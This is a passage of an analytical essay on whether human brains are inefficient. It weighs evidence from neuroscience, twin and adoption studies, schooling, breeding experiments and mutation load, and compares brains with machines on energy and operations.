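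### Is a bigger neuron better hardware?

The chip test counts anything engineers could change without making a new chip as software, so it puts the two surgical findings in different categories. The speed of a spike is hardware because it depends on ion channels and membranes, much as a chip's speed depends on its transistors. Dendritic length counts as architecture, and therefore as software, because dendrites determine how many inputs a neuron can combine, and an engineer can change the number of inputs to an artificial neuron in code. In living tissue the two are correlated. Among 21 neurons for which Goriounova and colleagues had both measurements, dendritic length explained 30 percent of the variation in how well spikes kept their speed.

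None of these studies measured energy use. Longer dendrites have more membrane to keep charged, and faster spikes may need larger currents, so each neuron in the higher-scoring patients may have used more energy. Without that measurement, nobody can say whether those patients' brains performed more operations per joule.

The differences in speed were also modest. During rapid firing, spikes rose 26 percent faster in patients with IQs above 100 than in the rest. Even if all of that carried over into performance, which is doubtful, the higher-IQ group would perform only 1.26 times as well. By comparison, in complex jobs, a worker at the edge of the top 1 percent produces nearly three times as much as a typical one.

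Goriounova and colleagues expect small differences between neurons to become large ones when multiplied across the cortex, and the commentary *Human Intelligence* makes a similar point about the cortex's 16 billion neurons. But the number of neurons can't enlarge an advantage by itself, because if every neuron does 2 percent more work, the cortex also does 2 percent more. A small advantage grows only when each step depends on the one before, as in a long proof.

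Other physical differences look more like settings, which an engineer could imitate in code. *Critical Dynamics in the Association Cortex Predict Higher Intelligence in Typically Developing* used children's brain rhythms to estimate the balance between signals that excite neurons and signals that inhibit them. Children tended to have higher IQs if this balance was closer to the point where activity neither dies out nor spreads out of control, at least in the regions that combine information from several senses. The balance explained about 5 percent of the variance in IQ.

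All these measurements are also hard to interpret because experience changes the brain. Genç and colleagues note that learning makes dendrites and synapses grow in some places and retract in others. People with high IQs may have longer dendrites because they have read more, in which case the physical difference is a result of learning, not an alternative explanation to it.

### Different lives, different training data

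Cannell objected to premise 3, arguing that nobody can fairly compare the mental software of two people who have learned from different lives. AI researchers have the same problem with neural networks. Two copies of one network will perform very differently at chess if one has trained on chess games and the other on recipes, and the gap is not evidence about the network's design. Cannell added that comparisons between people always have this problem.

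Some people share their genes but not their upbringing. Thomas Bouchard and colleagues (1990), in *Sources of Human Psychological Differences*, tested identical twins who had grown up in separate homes. Across 48 pairs, the correlation between the twins' IQs was 0.69. If people differed mostly because of their experiences, the correlation should have been much lower. But these twins all grew up in societies with schools, books and television, and adoption agencies tend to choose similar kinds of home. So the result shows that people with the same genes end up with similar IQs when their experiences differ by an ordinary amount, but not what would happen if one twin had never gone to school.

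Adoption can also separate the effect of a home from the effect of genes. In *Family Environment and the Malleability of Cognitive Ability*, Kenneth Kendler, Eric Turkheimer and colleagues (2015) compared 436 pairs of Swedish brothers. In each pair, one brother grew up with his biological parents and the other with adoptive parents, who were usually better educated. At about 18, the adopted brothers scored 4.4 IQ points higher on average, nearly a third of a standard deviation.

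Schooling provides the best evidence that learning itself changes test scores. In *How Much Does Education Improve Intelligence?*, Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) combined 42 data sets covering more than 600,000 people. They used only studies that could separate the effect of schooling from the tendency of brighter children to stay in school longer.

| How the studies isolated the effect of schooling | IQ points per extra year |
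|---|---|
| Adjusting for an IQ test taken before the schooling differed | 1.2 |
| Comparing people before and after a law made them stay longer | 2.1 |
| Comparing children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 5.2 |
| All three combined | 3.4 |

The last design gives the highest figure partly because its subjects are children, often tested soon after the lessons. For adults, the figure from changes in the law is safer to use. If the years people spend at school have a standard deviation of 2.5, then differences in schooling produce a standard deviation of about 5 IQ points, or 12 percent of the variance in IQ. This leaves out the quality of the schools and everything people learn elsewhere.

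### The limits of practice

Differences in practice explain less of the variation in performance than many people expect. Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald combined 88 studies in *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014). They found that practice accounted for 26 percent of the variance in performance at games, 21 percent in music and 18 percent in sports, but only 4 percent in education and less than 1 percent in professions. These figures could be too low because many of the studies relied on people's memories of how much they had practised, which may be faulty. They could also be too high because success encourages people to practise.

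Chess players differ widely in how much practice they need to become masters. *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness, and Starting Age in Chess* (Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli, 2007) reports a survey of 104 Argentine players. One became a master after about 3,000 hours of practice, while another needed about 23,600, nearly eight times as many. Unlike IQ scores, hours can be compared as a ratio. Assuming a brain uses 20 watts, the first player's brain used 60 kilowatt-hours during practice and the second's about 470. The ratio compares the two most extreme masters in a small survey, and an hour with a good coach may teach as much as several hours of casual games. Still, few other measurements come as close to comparing people's training efficiency, meaning how little computation they need to learn something.

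Comparing identical twins helps test whether practice causes differences in ability. *Practice Does Not Make Perfect* (2014), a study of about 10,500 Swedish twins by Miriam Mosing and colleagues, found that when one identical twin had practised music more than the other, that twin was no better at telling pitches, melodies and rhythms apart. The tests measured listening skill rather than the ability to play an instrument, which does take practice. The inclination to practise was also partly inherited, so some of what looks like the effect of experience begins with genes.

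### What heritability shows

The heritability of a trait is the share of its variance, in a particular population, that goes with genetic differences:

heritability = genetic variance / total variance.

The correlation between identical twins who grew up in unrelated homes estimates heritability directly, so Bouchard's figure implies a heritability of about 69 percent. Most twin studies instead compare identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If fraternal twins' upbringings are as similar as identical twins', heritability is about twice the difference between the two correlations. Claire Haworth and colleagues (2010), in *The Heritability of General Cognitive Ability Increases Linearly from Childhood to Young Adulthood*, applied this method to 11,000 pairs of twins and found a heritability of 41 percent at age 9, 55 percent at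 12 and 66 percent at 17.

DNA studies have given much lower figures. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) combined data on 269,867 people and estimated that common genetic variants account for about 19 percent of the variance in intelligence. Part of the gap comes from rare variants, which such studies miss. Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation and Mapping of the Missing Heritability of Human Phenotypes*, included rare variants by using whole genomes from 347,630 people in UK Biobank. Averaged over 34 traits, the genomes captured about 88 percent of the heritability estimated by comparing relatives in the same database. That average may not hold for intelligence, and those comparisons tend to give lower figures than twin studies do. Twin studies may overestimate heritability if parents treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins. DNA studies of unrelated people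 can also mislead, because parents provide both genes and a home, so effects of upbringing can look genetic.

None of these percentages limits what learning can do. If every child went to the same school, differences in schooling would disappear and heritability would rise, even though nobody's genes had changed. Average scores in many industrial countries rose by about three IQ points a decade during much of the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. Heritability rises with age in Haworth's data, which suggests that genes partly work through experience. Older children choose more of their own books, friends and hobbies, so a small inherited advantage can lead a child to seek out better material to learn from.

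More importantly for premise 3, even a heritability of 100 percent wouldn't show whether the differences come from hardware or software. A gene might improve the ion channels in every neuron, change how regions connect or make a child more curious. *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence* reports that genes associated with intelligence tend to be active in pyramidal neurons. These cells carry the signals, form much of the wiring and store much of what a person learns, so the finding is consistent with differences in cells, wiring or learning.

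### Can a brain learn its own architecture?

The participant who proposed the chip test had argued that culture can't change the architecture, learning rates or reward signals that the brain inherits. Evolution set these long before anyone did science or ran a complicated project, and the participant asked whether Cannell really thought they were close to optimal for such work.

Cannell didn't think an engineer could gain much by changing the architecture. He argued that architecture is mostly a pattern of wiring, which is just a set of connection strengths, many of them zero. A large, flexible network can therefore learn its architecture as it learns everything else. If the starting design made a big difference, the network wasn't flexible enough. He added that artificial networks can't easily change their architecture after training either, because the connection strengths they have learned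 depend on it.

This answer applies much better to architecture than to the other settings. A network that starts with a poor learning rate can't easily correct it by learning, since the learning rate governs how it learns. Rewards also shape what a person learns. A child who enjoys puzzles will do thousands of them without encouragement, and will reach adulthood with different training data from a sibling who finds them dull. Even for architecture, a network that has to discover a good design may need far more examples than one that starts with it.

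The participant then argued that a crowd of chimpanzees working together at high speed would do far less science than one human, so a bigger or better brain evidently made a great difference once. Cannell put the human advantage in training computation at about tenfold. A brain three times larger and a childhood twice as long account for a factor of six, which leaves less than a factor of two for changes in architecture and anything else. In his view, the decisive change was language, because it lets people learn from a compressed record of what everyone before them discovered, while chimpanzees learn only from their own lives.

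The participant asked why the gains should stop at the human brain. Cannell agreed that larger minds would acquire new skills, but he saw no reason to expect another change as profound as language. Comparing humans with chimpanzees can't settle this, because brain size, length of childhood and language all changed together.

Evidence from people fits Cannell's view less well. Unrelated children who grow up in the same adoptive home have almost uncorrelated IQs by adulthood, while identical twins who grow up apart still have similar IQs. If a flexible network learned everything important from its data, one would expect something closer to the reverse. Cannell can answer that siblings in one home still have different experiences, and that the twins share hardware as well as settings. He did attribute human diversity to hardware differences compounded by differences in experience. The remaining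 question is whether the inherited differences lie in cells or in settings, and neither twin studies nor genome studies can settle it.

### Factors that multiply

Learned content is the only source of differences that we can attribute to software with much confidence, because laws that keep children in school change their test scores without changing their genes. Judging by the figures for schooling and practice, learning accounts for perhaps a tenth to a quarter of the variation, depending on the skill. Between a fifth and two thirds of the variation is associated with inherited differences, which nobody can yet divide between cells and settings.

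If hardware explained the whole eightfold gap between the two chess masters, one man's neurons would have to perform eight times as many operations per joule as the other's. Nobody has measured operations per joule in people, but the studies of neurons give no sign of a difference that large. Software in the broad sense, learned or inherited, therefore probably accounts for most of any severalfold gap. That supports premise 3 as worded, but it doesn't show that the human design is poor, because the gap might lie mainly in learned content.

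Assigning each source a percentage of the difference is also misleading, because the sources' effects multiply. Suppose one student learns 50 percent more per hour than another and studies for twice as many hours. The first student learns 1.5 × 2 = 3 times as much, whereas adding the two advantages would give only 2.5 times. If neither student studied, the difference in learning speed would have no effect. Fast learners also tend to study more, since they usually find it more rewarding.

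The equation for useful work, *P* = *W* × *h* × *s*, has the same form. Here *s* = *d* × *l*, where *d* is the quality of the inherited settings and *l* is the quality of what a person has learned. For two people with the same *W*, the ratio of their performances is the product of their ratios of *h*, *d* and *l*. A tenfold gap in performance could therefore come from a gap of only 2.15 times in each, since 2.15³ is about 10. The typical brain's inherited settings would then be a little under half as good as the best performer's, whereas premise 4, taken at face value, implies that its software is only a tenth as good.

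## Whether evolutionary trade-offs explain the inefficiency

If the typical brain's inherited settings are only half as good as the best performer's, people with the better settings would seem to have an advantage, because they think better on the same amount of food. Natural selection has had thousands of generations to spread those settings. Premise 5 of the argument from human differences is that whatever kept them from spreading would not hold back a machine. Biologists have four main explanations for why a useful inherited trait stays uncommon.

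| Explanation | Why the better brain stays uncommon | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden cost | The better brain harms health, growth or fertility | Animals bred for learning get worse at something else |
| Balanced strategies | Each type of mind does best in its own niche, or while it is rare | Common gene variants with sizeable effects, and people who are strong in one ability but weak in another |
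| Harmful mutations | New mutations damage brains about as fast as selection removes the damage | Many rare variants, most of which lower ability and health together |
| Slow or blind search | Evolution has not had time, or every small step from the present design makes it worse | Unused genetic variation, or a design that only a large change could improve |

Hidden drawbacks and balanced strategies are both trade-offs, so either could undermine premise 5. If harmful mutations or evolution's slow search explain the shortfall, the argument gets stronger, because engineers don't have to copy the brain's mutations and can change many parts of a design at once.

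Cannell relied on both kinds of trade-off. He argued that evolution shapes whole populations, which can settle into several equilibria and fill several niches, so a successful species should be diverse. He added that the abilities modern civilisation values often require a longer childhood for training, which isn't always a better evolutionary strategy than having children sooner. The commenter who had raised the differences between people replied that many trade-offs that mattered in evolution don't apply to software.

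### Has evolution already taken the easy gains?

In *Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996) once defended a rule that seems to count against premise 5: "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". (Algernon is a fictional mouse made more intelligent by surgery.) He reasoned that if one mutation could make people much cleverer without drawbacks, it would already have appeared and spread.

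Evolution has plausibly found the mutations that bring large gains. Each letter of human DNA has about a 1 in 100 million chance of changing each time a parent passes it on. In a population of a million, any given letter therefore changes in somebody about once every 50 generations. Most new mutations die out by chance, even useful ones. But a mutation that increases the number of surviving children by 5 percent has about a 10 percent chance of becoming established, so it needs to appear only about ten times. With an advantage of 0.1 percent, the chance is only about 1 in 500 each time, so evolution could easily have missed many gains that small.

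A commenter under the forum post *Intelligence is highly beneficial in any environment* objected that the argument proves too much, because it would also rule out any species evolving a useful ability that others lack. Yudkowsky's law partly avoids this objection because it covers only "simple" changes, and most new abilities take many steps. He also wrote that the law was not absolute, since people could design sets of changes that are each harmful alone but useful together, which evolution would take a very long time to assemble. He later dismissed the formulation as a product of his youth.

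Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig made a more careful case in *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* (2011). They were writing about drugs that are supposed to improve thinking, and they distinguished trade-offs within one task from trade-offs between tasks. Within a task, more of a good thing can be too much. Someone who gives up on each idea too soon finishes nothing, while someone who never gives up wastes time on dead ends. They model this with a payoff *F*(*t*) that grows ever more slowly with the time *t* spent on one goal, and a delay *T* for switching to the next. The average payoff per second is

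*F*(*t*) / (*t* + *T*).

In their example, *F*(*t*) = 1 − e^(−0.6*t*) and *T* is 5 seconds. The best time to switch is after about 2.9 seconds, which gives a payoff of 0.104 a second. The payoff falls to 0.067 with persisting for 10 seconds and to 0.075 with giving up after 1 second. Drug studies fit this pattern. Modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, improved performance in people with lower IQs but not in those with higher ones. Amphetamines helped weaker performers on a word-association task and impaired stronger ones.

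As an example of a trade-off between tasks, Hills and Hertwig cite Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whose memory had no obvious limit. He complained that he was bad at remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression. They also argue that once evolution has balanced two traits, increasing one further helps less than the resulting loss in the other hurts.

That last point is correct, but it leaves more room for improvement than it seems to. Suppose two abilities share 100 units of some resource, each ability equals the square root of its share, and evolutionary success depends on their sum. An even split maximizes the sum. Moving to 60 and 40 raises one ability by 9.5 percent and lowers the other by 10.6 percent, but the sum falls by only 0.5 percent. An engineer who wanted only the first ability would accept that trade.

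Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned this kind of reasoning into a test for proposed improvements to human beings. Anyone who proposes one should ask "why have we not already evolved to be that way?" An updated version, Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, accepts three kinds of answer:

- Conditions have changed. Food is now plentiful, for example, so a brain that burns more calories is no longer a danger to its owner.
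- Evolution couldn't produce the improvement. It had no way to make silicon chips, and it can get stuck on a design that every small change makes worse.
- Evolution was "aiming" at something else. It rewards surviving offspring, while people may want theorems.

According to a comment under the forum post *Humans shouldn't make themselves smarter*, *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* makes an argument that its main author considered quite similar to Bostrom's, since both allow for enhancement by people who understand the constraints.

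All three answers apply to a thinking machine, so it passes the test easily. Passing would explain why evolution didn't build a better mind, but it doesn't show that a better design exists.

### Flies, wasps, guppies and hungry mice

Breeding experiments can test directly for hidden costs. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) let flies lay eggs on two flavours of food, one laced with bitter quinine. Some hours later they offered both flavours again without the quinine, and they bred the next generation from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. Flies that remembered which flavour had been bitter therefore left more offspring. Within about 20 generations, the selected populations learned much better than unselected ones. In at least one set of selected populations, the improvement carried over to a task that involved a different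 behaviour, other stimuli and another kind of punishment.

Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, found that larvae from the better-learning populations consistently did worse in competition with other larvae. This disadvantage didn't depend on whether the flies ever used their ability to learn. Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *An operating cost of learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, tested whether using the ability brought a further disadvantage, by comparing flies that repeatedly had to learn with genetically similar flies that did not.

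Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that flies bred for learning had lifespans about 15 percent shorter than unselected flies. They also tested flies that other researchers had bred for long life, and these learned almost 40 percent less well when young. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) reports that fly populations that adapted to poor food also became worse at learning.

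Other insects seem to gain better learning with smaller trade-offs. *What are the costs of learning?* describes a parasitic wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, that researchers bred for fast learning. After 10 generations, the wasps learned readily, and their brains were no larger than those of unselected wasps. The researchers compared lifespan, fat reserves, body size and egg production and found only modest trade-offs.

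Of these animals, the wasps come closest to supporting the argument, because they learned faster with brains of the same size. But nobody measured how much energy their brains used.

Even the harm seen in flies may be temporary. A gene variant that improves learning may damage something else, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that evolution can often repair such damage later through changes in other genes. Twenty generations is too short for this, so the experiments can't show whether the harm is permanent.

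The best-known experiment in vertebrates selected guppies for brain size. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues started with 75 pairs in each of three populations. They could weigh a brain only by killing the fish, so they let each pair breed first and then kept the young of parents whose brains were unusually large or small for their body length. *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* gives the cut-offs as the top and bottom quarter of pairs.

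The large-brained and small-brained lines quickly diverged in relative brain size. The difference was 9 percent after two generations, according to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, and 13.6 percent in the fourth, according to *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that the difference was 15.4 percent by the fifth generation and that the large-brained fish had 11.9 percent more neurons.

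Large-brained females did better on a test of learning to tell different numbers of symbols apart. Large-brained males had guts about 20 percent smaller than those of small-brained males, and the difference for females was about 8 percent. The "expensive tissue" hypothesis predicts this, because guts also use a lot of energy. Large-brained fish also had 19 percent fewer young in their first brood than small-brained fish.

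Later results are mixed. Healy and Rowe doubted that the test showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their interpretation of the guppy results in a reply, *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In a harder test, in which the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict how females learned. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that brain size affected survival only in females. Not all traits trade off against brain size, since males with larger brains also had more developed sexual traits.

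The gut result may not extend to people either. Leslie Aiello, the anthropologist who co-proposed the expensive-tissue hypothesis, told National Geographic that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies (*Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*). Wilcox notes in *Expensive Organs* that comparisons between primate species don't show a trade-off between gut and brain.

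The guppies are weak evidence about premise 5. They had more brain tissue, which needs more energy, whereas the argument from human differences is about brains that do more with the same energy.

In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) kept mice on short rations and recorded from neurons in the visual cortex. The neurons used 29 percent less energy on the currents at their synapses but still fired about as often. Their responses became noisier. Each neuron responds best to edges at a particular angle, and the range of angles it responded to widened by 32 percent. The hungry mice were also worse at telling similar patterns apart. Giving them leptin, a hormone that signals how much fat the body has stored, restored the precision of the neurons' responses.

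The mouse brain can therefore give up precision to save energy within one lifetime. This is evidence of a trade-off inside the brain, whereas the flies' loss of competitive ability could have arisen anywhere in the body.

### Food, birth and childhood

Feeding a large brain is hardest for children. Bostrom and colleagues put the brain's share of a newborn's metabolism at 60 percent, and Scientific American puts it at 65 percent of the calories burned at rest. Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues (2014), in *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development*, combined brain scans with growth records and found that the share peaks later, rising from a little over half of resting energy use at birth to 66 percent at about age five, or 43 percent of a child's total daily energy needs. Children's bodies also grow most slowly at around the age when their brains use the most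 energy. Kuzawa and colleagues suggest that human childhood is so long partly because the brain's energy needs slow the body's growth.

Adults faced an energy limit too. According to Scientific American, the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that great apes already spend up to eight hours a day finding food, although their brains use only about 9 percent of their calories. She thinks our ancestors could support a brain that uses 20 percent only because cooking let them get more calories from their food.

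Birth is a more doubtful limit on brain size. Hills and Hertwig give the usual explanation, that a pelvis wide enough for an easy birth would make walking less efficient. Holly Dunsworth and colleagues dispute this in *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (2012), arguing that birth comes when the fetus needs more energy than its mother can supply, and that a somewhat wider pelvis would hardly affect walking. Most brain growth also happens after birth, so the pelvis can't directly limit an adult's brain size.

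Even if these drawbacks were small, they could stop a trait from spreading. Judging by the link between brain volume and IQ, someone 15 IQ points above average has a brain that uses about half a watt more, or 10 kilocalories a day, which is less than half a percent of what an adult eats. But selection can act on a difference of 0.1 percent in the number of surviving children if it persists for long enough. To detect such a difference reliably, researchers would need about nine million people in each group, assuming people average two children with a standard deviation of 1.5. Failing to find a hidden drawback is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

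### The burden of harmful mutations

Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller compared the evolutionary explanations in *The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality* (2007). They concluded that a balance between strategies best explains differences in personality, because a bold person may do better in some surroundings and a cautious one in others. For differences in intelligence, they favoured harmful mutations as the explanation, because so many genes affect the brain that mutation is always damaging some of them, and selection removes the damage slowly.

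The balance between mutation and selection is easy to calculate. If mutation damages a gene at a rate *μ* per generation, and each damaged copy lowers its carrier's expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*, damaged copies settle at a frequency of about

*q* = *μ* / *s*.

If *μ* is 1 in 100,000 and *s* is 0.1 percent, then *q* is 1 percent. If 10,000 genes affect the brain and everyone has two copies of each, the average person carries 200 damaged copies. The number varies by chance, but 95 percent of people carry between about 172 and 228, and everyone carries some.

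Suppose, purely for illustration, that each damaged copy lowers mental performance by about half a percent. The person with 172 would then perform about 1.3 times as well as the person with 228, while a brain with no damage would perform about 2.7 times as well as the average one. Differences between people could therefore be much smaller than the gap between people and the undamaged design.

Several studies support the mutation explanation. *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence and personality* (Hill et al., 2018) studied about 20,000 people in Scottish families and found that more than half of the genetic variation in intelligence came from variants that standard DNA tests capture poorly, many of them probably rare. *The impact of rare protein-coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* (Chen et al., 2023) examined 485,930 adults and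 identified eight genes in which rare variants had large effects on cognitive performance. Some of these genes are also involved in disorders of brain development.

Children of related parents provide another test, because they more often inherit two damaged copies of the same gene. In *Directional dominance on stature and cognition in diverse human populations* (2015), Peter Joshi and colleagues analysed DNA from 354,224 people. They estimated that children of first cousins are on average 1.2 centimetres shorter than other people and have 10 months less education. If gene variants that have an effect only when someone inherits two copies raised ability as often as they lowered it, the average effect would be about zero.

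Genes for intelligence also don't appear to harm health in general. Savage and colleagues found that common variants linked to higher intelligence tend to go with a lower risk of schizophrenia, attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and Alzheimer's disease. Autism is an exception, with a positive genetic correlation of about 0.2. If these variants generally harmed health, more disorders would show a positive correlation, as autism does.

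Still, harmful mutations can't explain all of the variation in intelligence. Common variants account for about 19 percent of it, and selection should have kept a clearly harmful variant rare. Some of the common variants probably have effects too small for selection to act on. Others could result from a balance like the one Cannell described. But such a balance should leave some common variants with sizeable effects, and large studies have found thousands with tiny effects.

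### Has there been enough time?

Selection spreads a single genetic variant slowly. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that a variant with a 0.1 percent advantage takes 9,200 generations to spread from 0.01 percent of the population to half of it. At 25 years a generation, that is 230,000 years, about as long as our species has existed. They describe the variant as recessive, meaning it works only in people with two copies, but their figure fits a variant that helps anyone with even one copy. A recessive variant would take about 10 million generations, because at first almost nobody would have two copies.

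Selection on a trait can be much faster, because it slightly shifts the frequencies of thousands of variants at once. The flies, wasps and guppies all changed within 20 generations using variation that their populations already had. *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* (Nepoux, Babin and colleagues, 2015) reports substantial inherited differences in learning among 12 inbred lines from one natural population. Too little time can therefore explain why particular variants are rare, but it is a poor explanation for why average ability isn't higher, because the variation needed to raise it was available if greater ability had been beneficial overall.

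Ancient DNA gives some evidence that human ability was still changing. In a 2024 preprint, *Pervasive findings of directional selection realize the promise of ancient DNA to elucidate human adaptation*, Ali Akbari and colleagues compared the DNA of 8,433 people who lived in western Eurasia over the past 14,000 years with that of 6,510 people alive today. Gene variants now associated with higher intelligence test scores, more schooling and higher household income became more common. Akbari and colleagues warn that nobody knows how these variants affected people 5,000 years ago, when there were no schools or intelligence tests. The variants may have spread because of some other effect.

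The trend can also reverse. In *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment* (2017), Augustine Kong and colleagues used records of 129,808 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990. People with more of the variants linked to education had fewer children and had them later, and the average genetic score was falling by about 0.01 standard deviations a decade. This resembles the trade-off Cannell had in mind, since long training delays having children. But contraception and universities are recent, so the Icelandic data can't show that the same trade-off limited ability in prehistory.

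Evolution may also have got stuck on an inefficient design. According to Scientific American, the neurobiologist Gerhard Roth thinks that honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have the same basic arrangement of circuits for vision, smell, navigation and memory of events. If separate lineages arrived at the same circuits, those circuits are unlikely to be an accident of one lineage's history. But they could still be only the best that can be built from neurons. The comparison also doesn't cover abstract reasoning, which has evolved separately far fewer times.

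### Breeding beyond the starting range

Farm animals and crops show how far selection can move a trait. Since 1896, researchers at the University of Illinois have bred maize for oil by planting the oiliest kernels each year. In a hundred generations, the oil content of the kernels rose from just under 5 percent to about 20 percent, far above that of any plant in the original field.

Chickens have changed even more. In *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005*, Martin Zuidhof and colleagues (2014) raised birds from three eras on the same feed. At eight weeks, the 1957 birds weighed 905 grams and the 2005 birds weighed 4,202 grams. If the weights of the 1957 birds had a standard deviation of 12 percent of the average, breeders moved the average by about 30 standard deviations. The 2005 birds also needed about half as much feed for each gram they gained.

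A simple model shows where such gains come from. Suppose *n* gene variants affect a trait, each equally strong and each present in half of all gene copies. A genome with the better version everywhere would then be √(2*n*) standard deviations above average. With *n* = 10,000, this is about 141, although no real individual comes near it. The figure is not a reliable estimate for intelligence, because effects that add up within the normal range would probably stop adding up long before that point. But the model and the chickens both suggest that the best possible individual could be far better than the best existing one.

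The same examples show why nature hadn't already produced such extremes. High-oil maize yields less grain. Fast-growing chickens often have bad legs and weak hearts, and farmers have to ration breeding birds' food to keep them healthy. These chickens excel at what breeders wanted but would do badly in the wild.

### Which trade-offs would bind a machine

Even if a hidden evolutionary trade-off fully explains why brains stayed as they are, it affects premise 5 only if a machine would face the same trade-off.

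| Trade-off | In a brain | In a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Extra brain activity takes energy from growth, other organs or offspring | Owners can supply more power, though the work done per joule stays the same |
| Birth | The mother has to feed and deliver a large-brained baby | No equivalent |
| Childhood | Long training delays having children | Training takes energy, but only once for all copies |
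| Persistence and switching | Too much focus wastes time, and too little finishes nothing | Same trade-off, perhaps with faster switching |
| Speed and accuracy | A quick decision rests on less evidence | Same trade-off |
| Precision and energy | Weaker signals are noisier | Same trade-off, but milder in digital machines |
| New learning and old memories | Changing a synapse can damage what it already stores | Same trade-off, but a machine can keep its old data |

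The trade-offs in the first three rows concern an animal's life, and most of them don't apply to a machine. If a brain is better only because it uses more power, and so needs more food, a machine could copy it and become more capable, but not more efficient. If people needed ten extra years of childhood for training, every generation would have to repeat them, whereas one training run can serve a million copies of a program.

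The other trade-offs come from mathematics or physics, but how much they limit performance can depend on the system. In Hills and Hertwig's model, cutting the switching delay from 5 seconds to 1 second more than doubles the best possible payoff, from 0.104 to 0.237 per second. An analog synapse needs four times as many ions for each extra bit of precision, while a standard digital multiplier needs only about 27 percent more circuitry to go from 8 bits to 9, because its size grows with the square of the number of bits. The trade-off between speed and accuracy is less flexible, since any system that averages independent noisy observations needs four times as many of them to halve the error.

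Memory involves a similar conflict. When an artificial neural network learns a new task, the changes to its connections can wipe out its ability to do an old one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Engineers reduce the problem by storing old examples and mixing them with the new ones, but this takes extra storage and computation. Shereshevskii's trouble with faces suggests that a learner that keeps every detail may also find it harder to recognise what several experiences have in common.

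Trade-offs of this kind probably don't explain most of the differences between people, because people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the others, and people with higher scores also react slightly faster on average. If trade-offs did explain most of the differences, fast thinkers would make more mistakes, and people with good memories would reason badly.

This evidence doesn't rule out a trade-off. People with bigger houses tend to own more expensive cars, even though money spent on a house can't be spent on a car, because some people have more money. Differences between brains could mask a trade-off in the same way if some brains had much more of a key resource than others. That resource can't be energy, which differs so little between healthy adults. But a person with fewer damaged genes or more efficient cells could be both faster and more accurate while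 still having to choose between speed and accuracy on any given problem.

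## Brains and machines compared on energy, operations and data

Comparing people with each other can't show how far a system could surpass the best human brain. Comparing people with machines sometimes can. If a task takes *N* operations on a system that performs *h* operations per joule, it needs an energy of

*E* = *N* / *h*.

Better hardware raises *h*, and better software lowers *N*. If a machine uses less energy than a brain to finish a task, and its hardware is no better, its software must be more efficient at that task. To use this test, we need to know how many operations a brain performs per joule.

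### How many operations match a brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how many FLOPs per second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task that a human brain can do. He did not look for the minimum, which might be far lower because a better design than the brain's might need less computation.

| Method | FLOPs a second |
|---|---|
| Count the signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
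| Scale up from the retina, using a simple model of what it does | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Scale up from the retina, using neural networks that predict its output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Scale up from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Compare how fast brains and computers move information | 10¹⁴ or less, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Apply the Landauer limit to 20 watts, using today's multiplier designs | At most about 10¹⁹ |

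Carlsmith gives most weight to the first method. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses receive 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes a second in total. He allows 1 to 100 FLOPs for each spike, since a single multiplication may not capture everything a spike does to the next neuron.

The methods that scale up from part of the brain depend more on guesswork. EfficientNet-B2, a program that recognises objects in photographs, needs about 10⁹ FLOPs per image, or 10¹⁰ a second at the ten images a second that people manage. For his middle estimate, Carlsmith assumes that fully matching human vision would take 100 times as much, and that object recognition occupies 1 percent of the visual cortex, or 0.01 to 0.1 percent of the brain. That gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOPs a second for the whole brain. He calls both assumptions "very made-up".

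He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10 percent. Dividing his main range by 20 watts gives 5 × 10¹¹ to 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per joule, a range too wide to show whether brains or chips are more energy-efficient.

### Operations per joule

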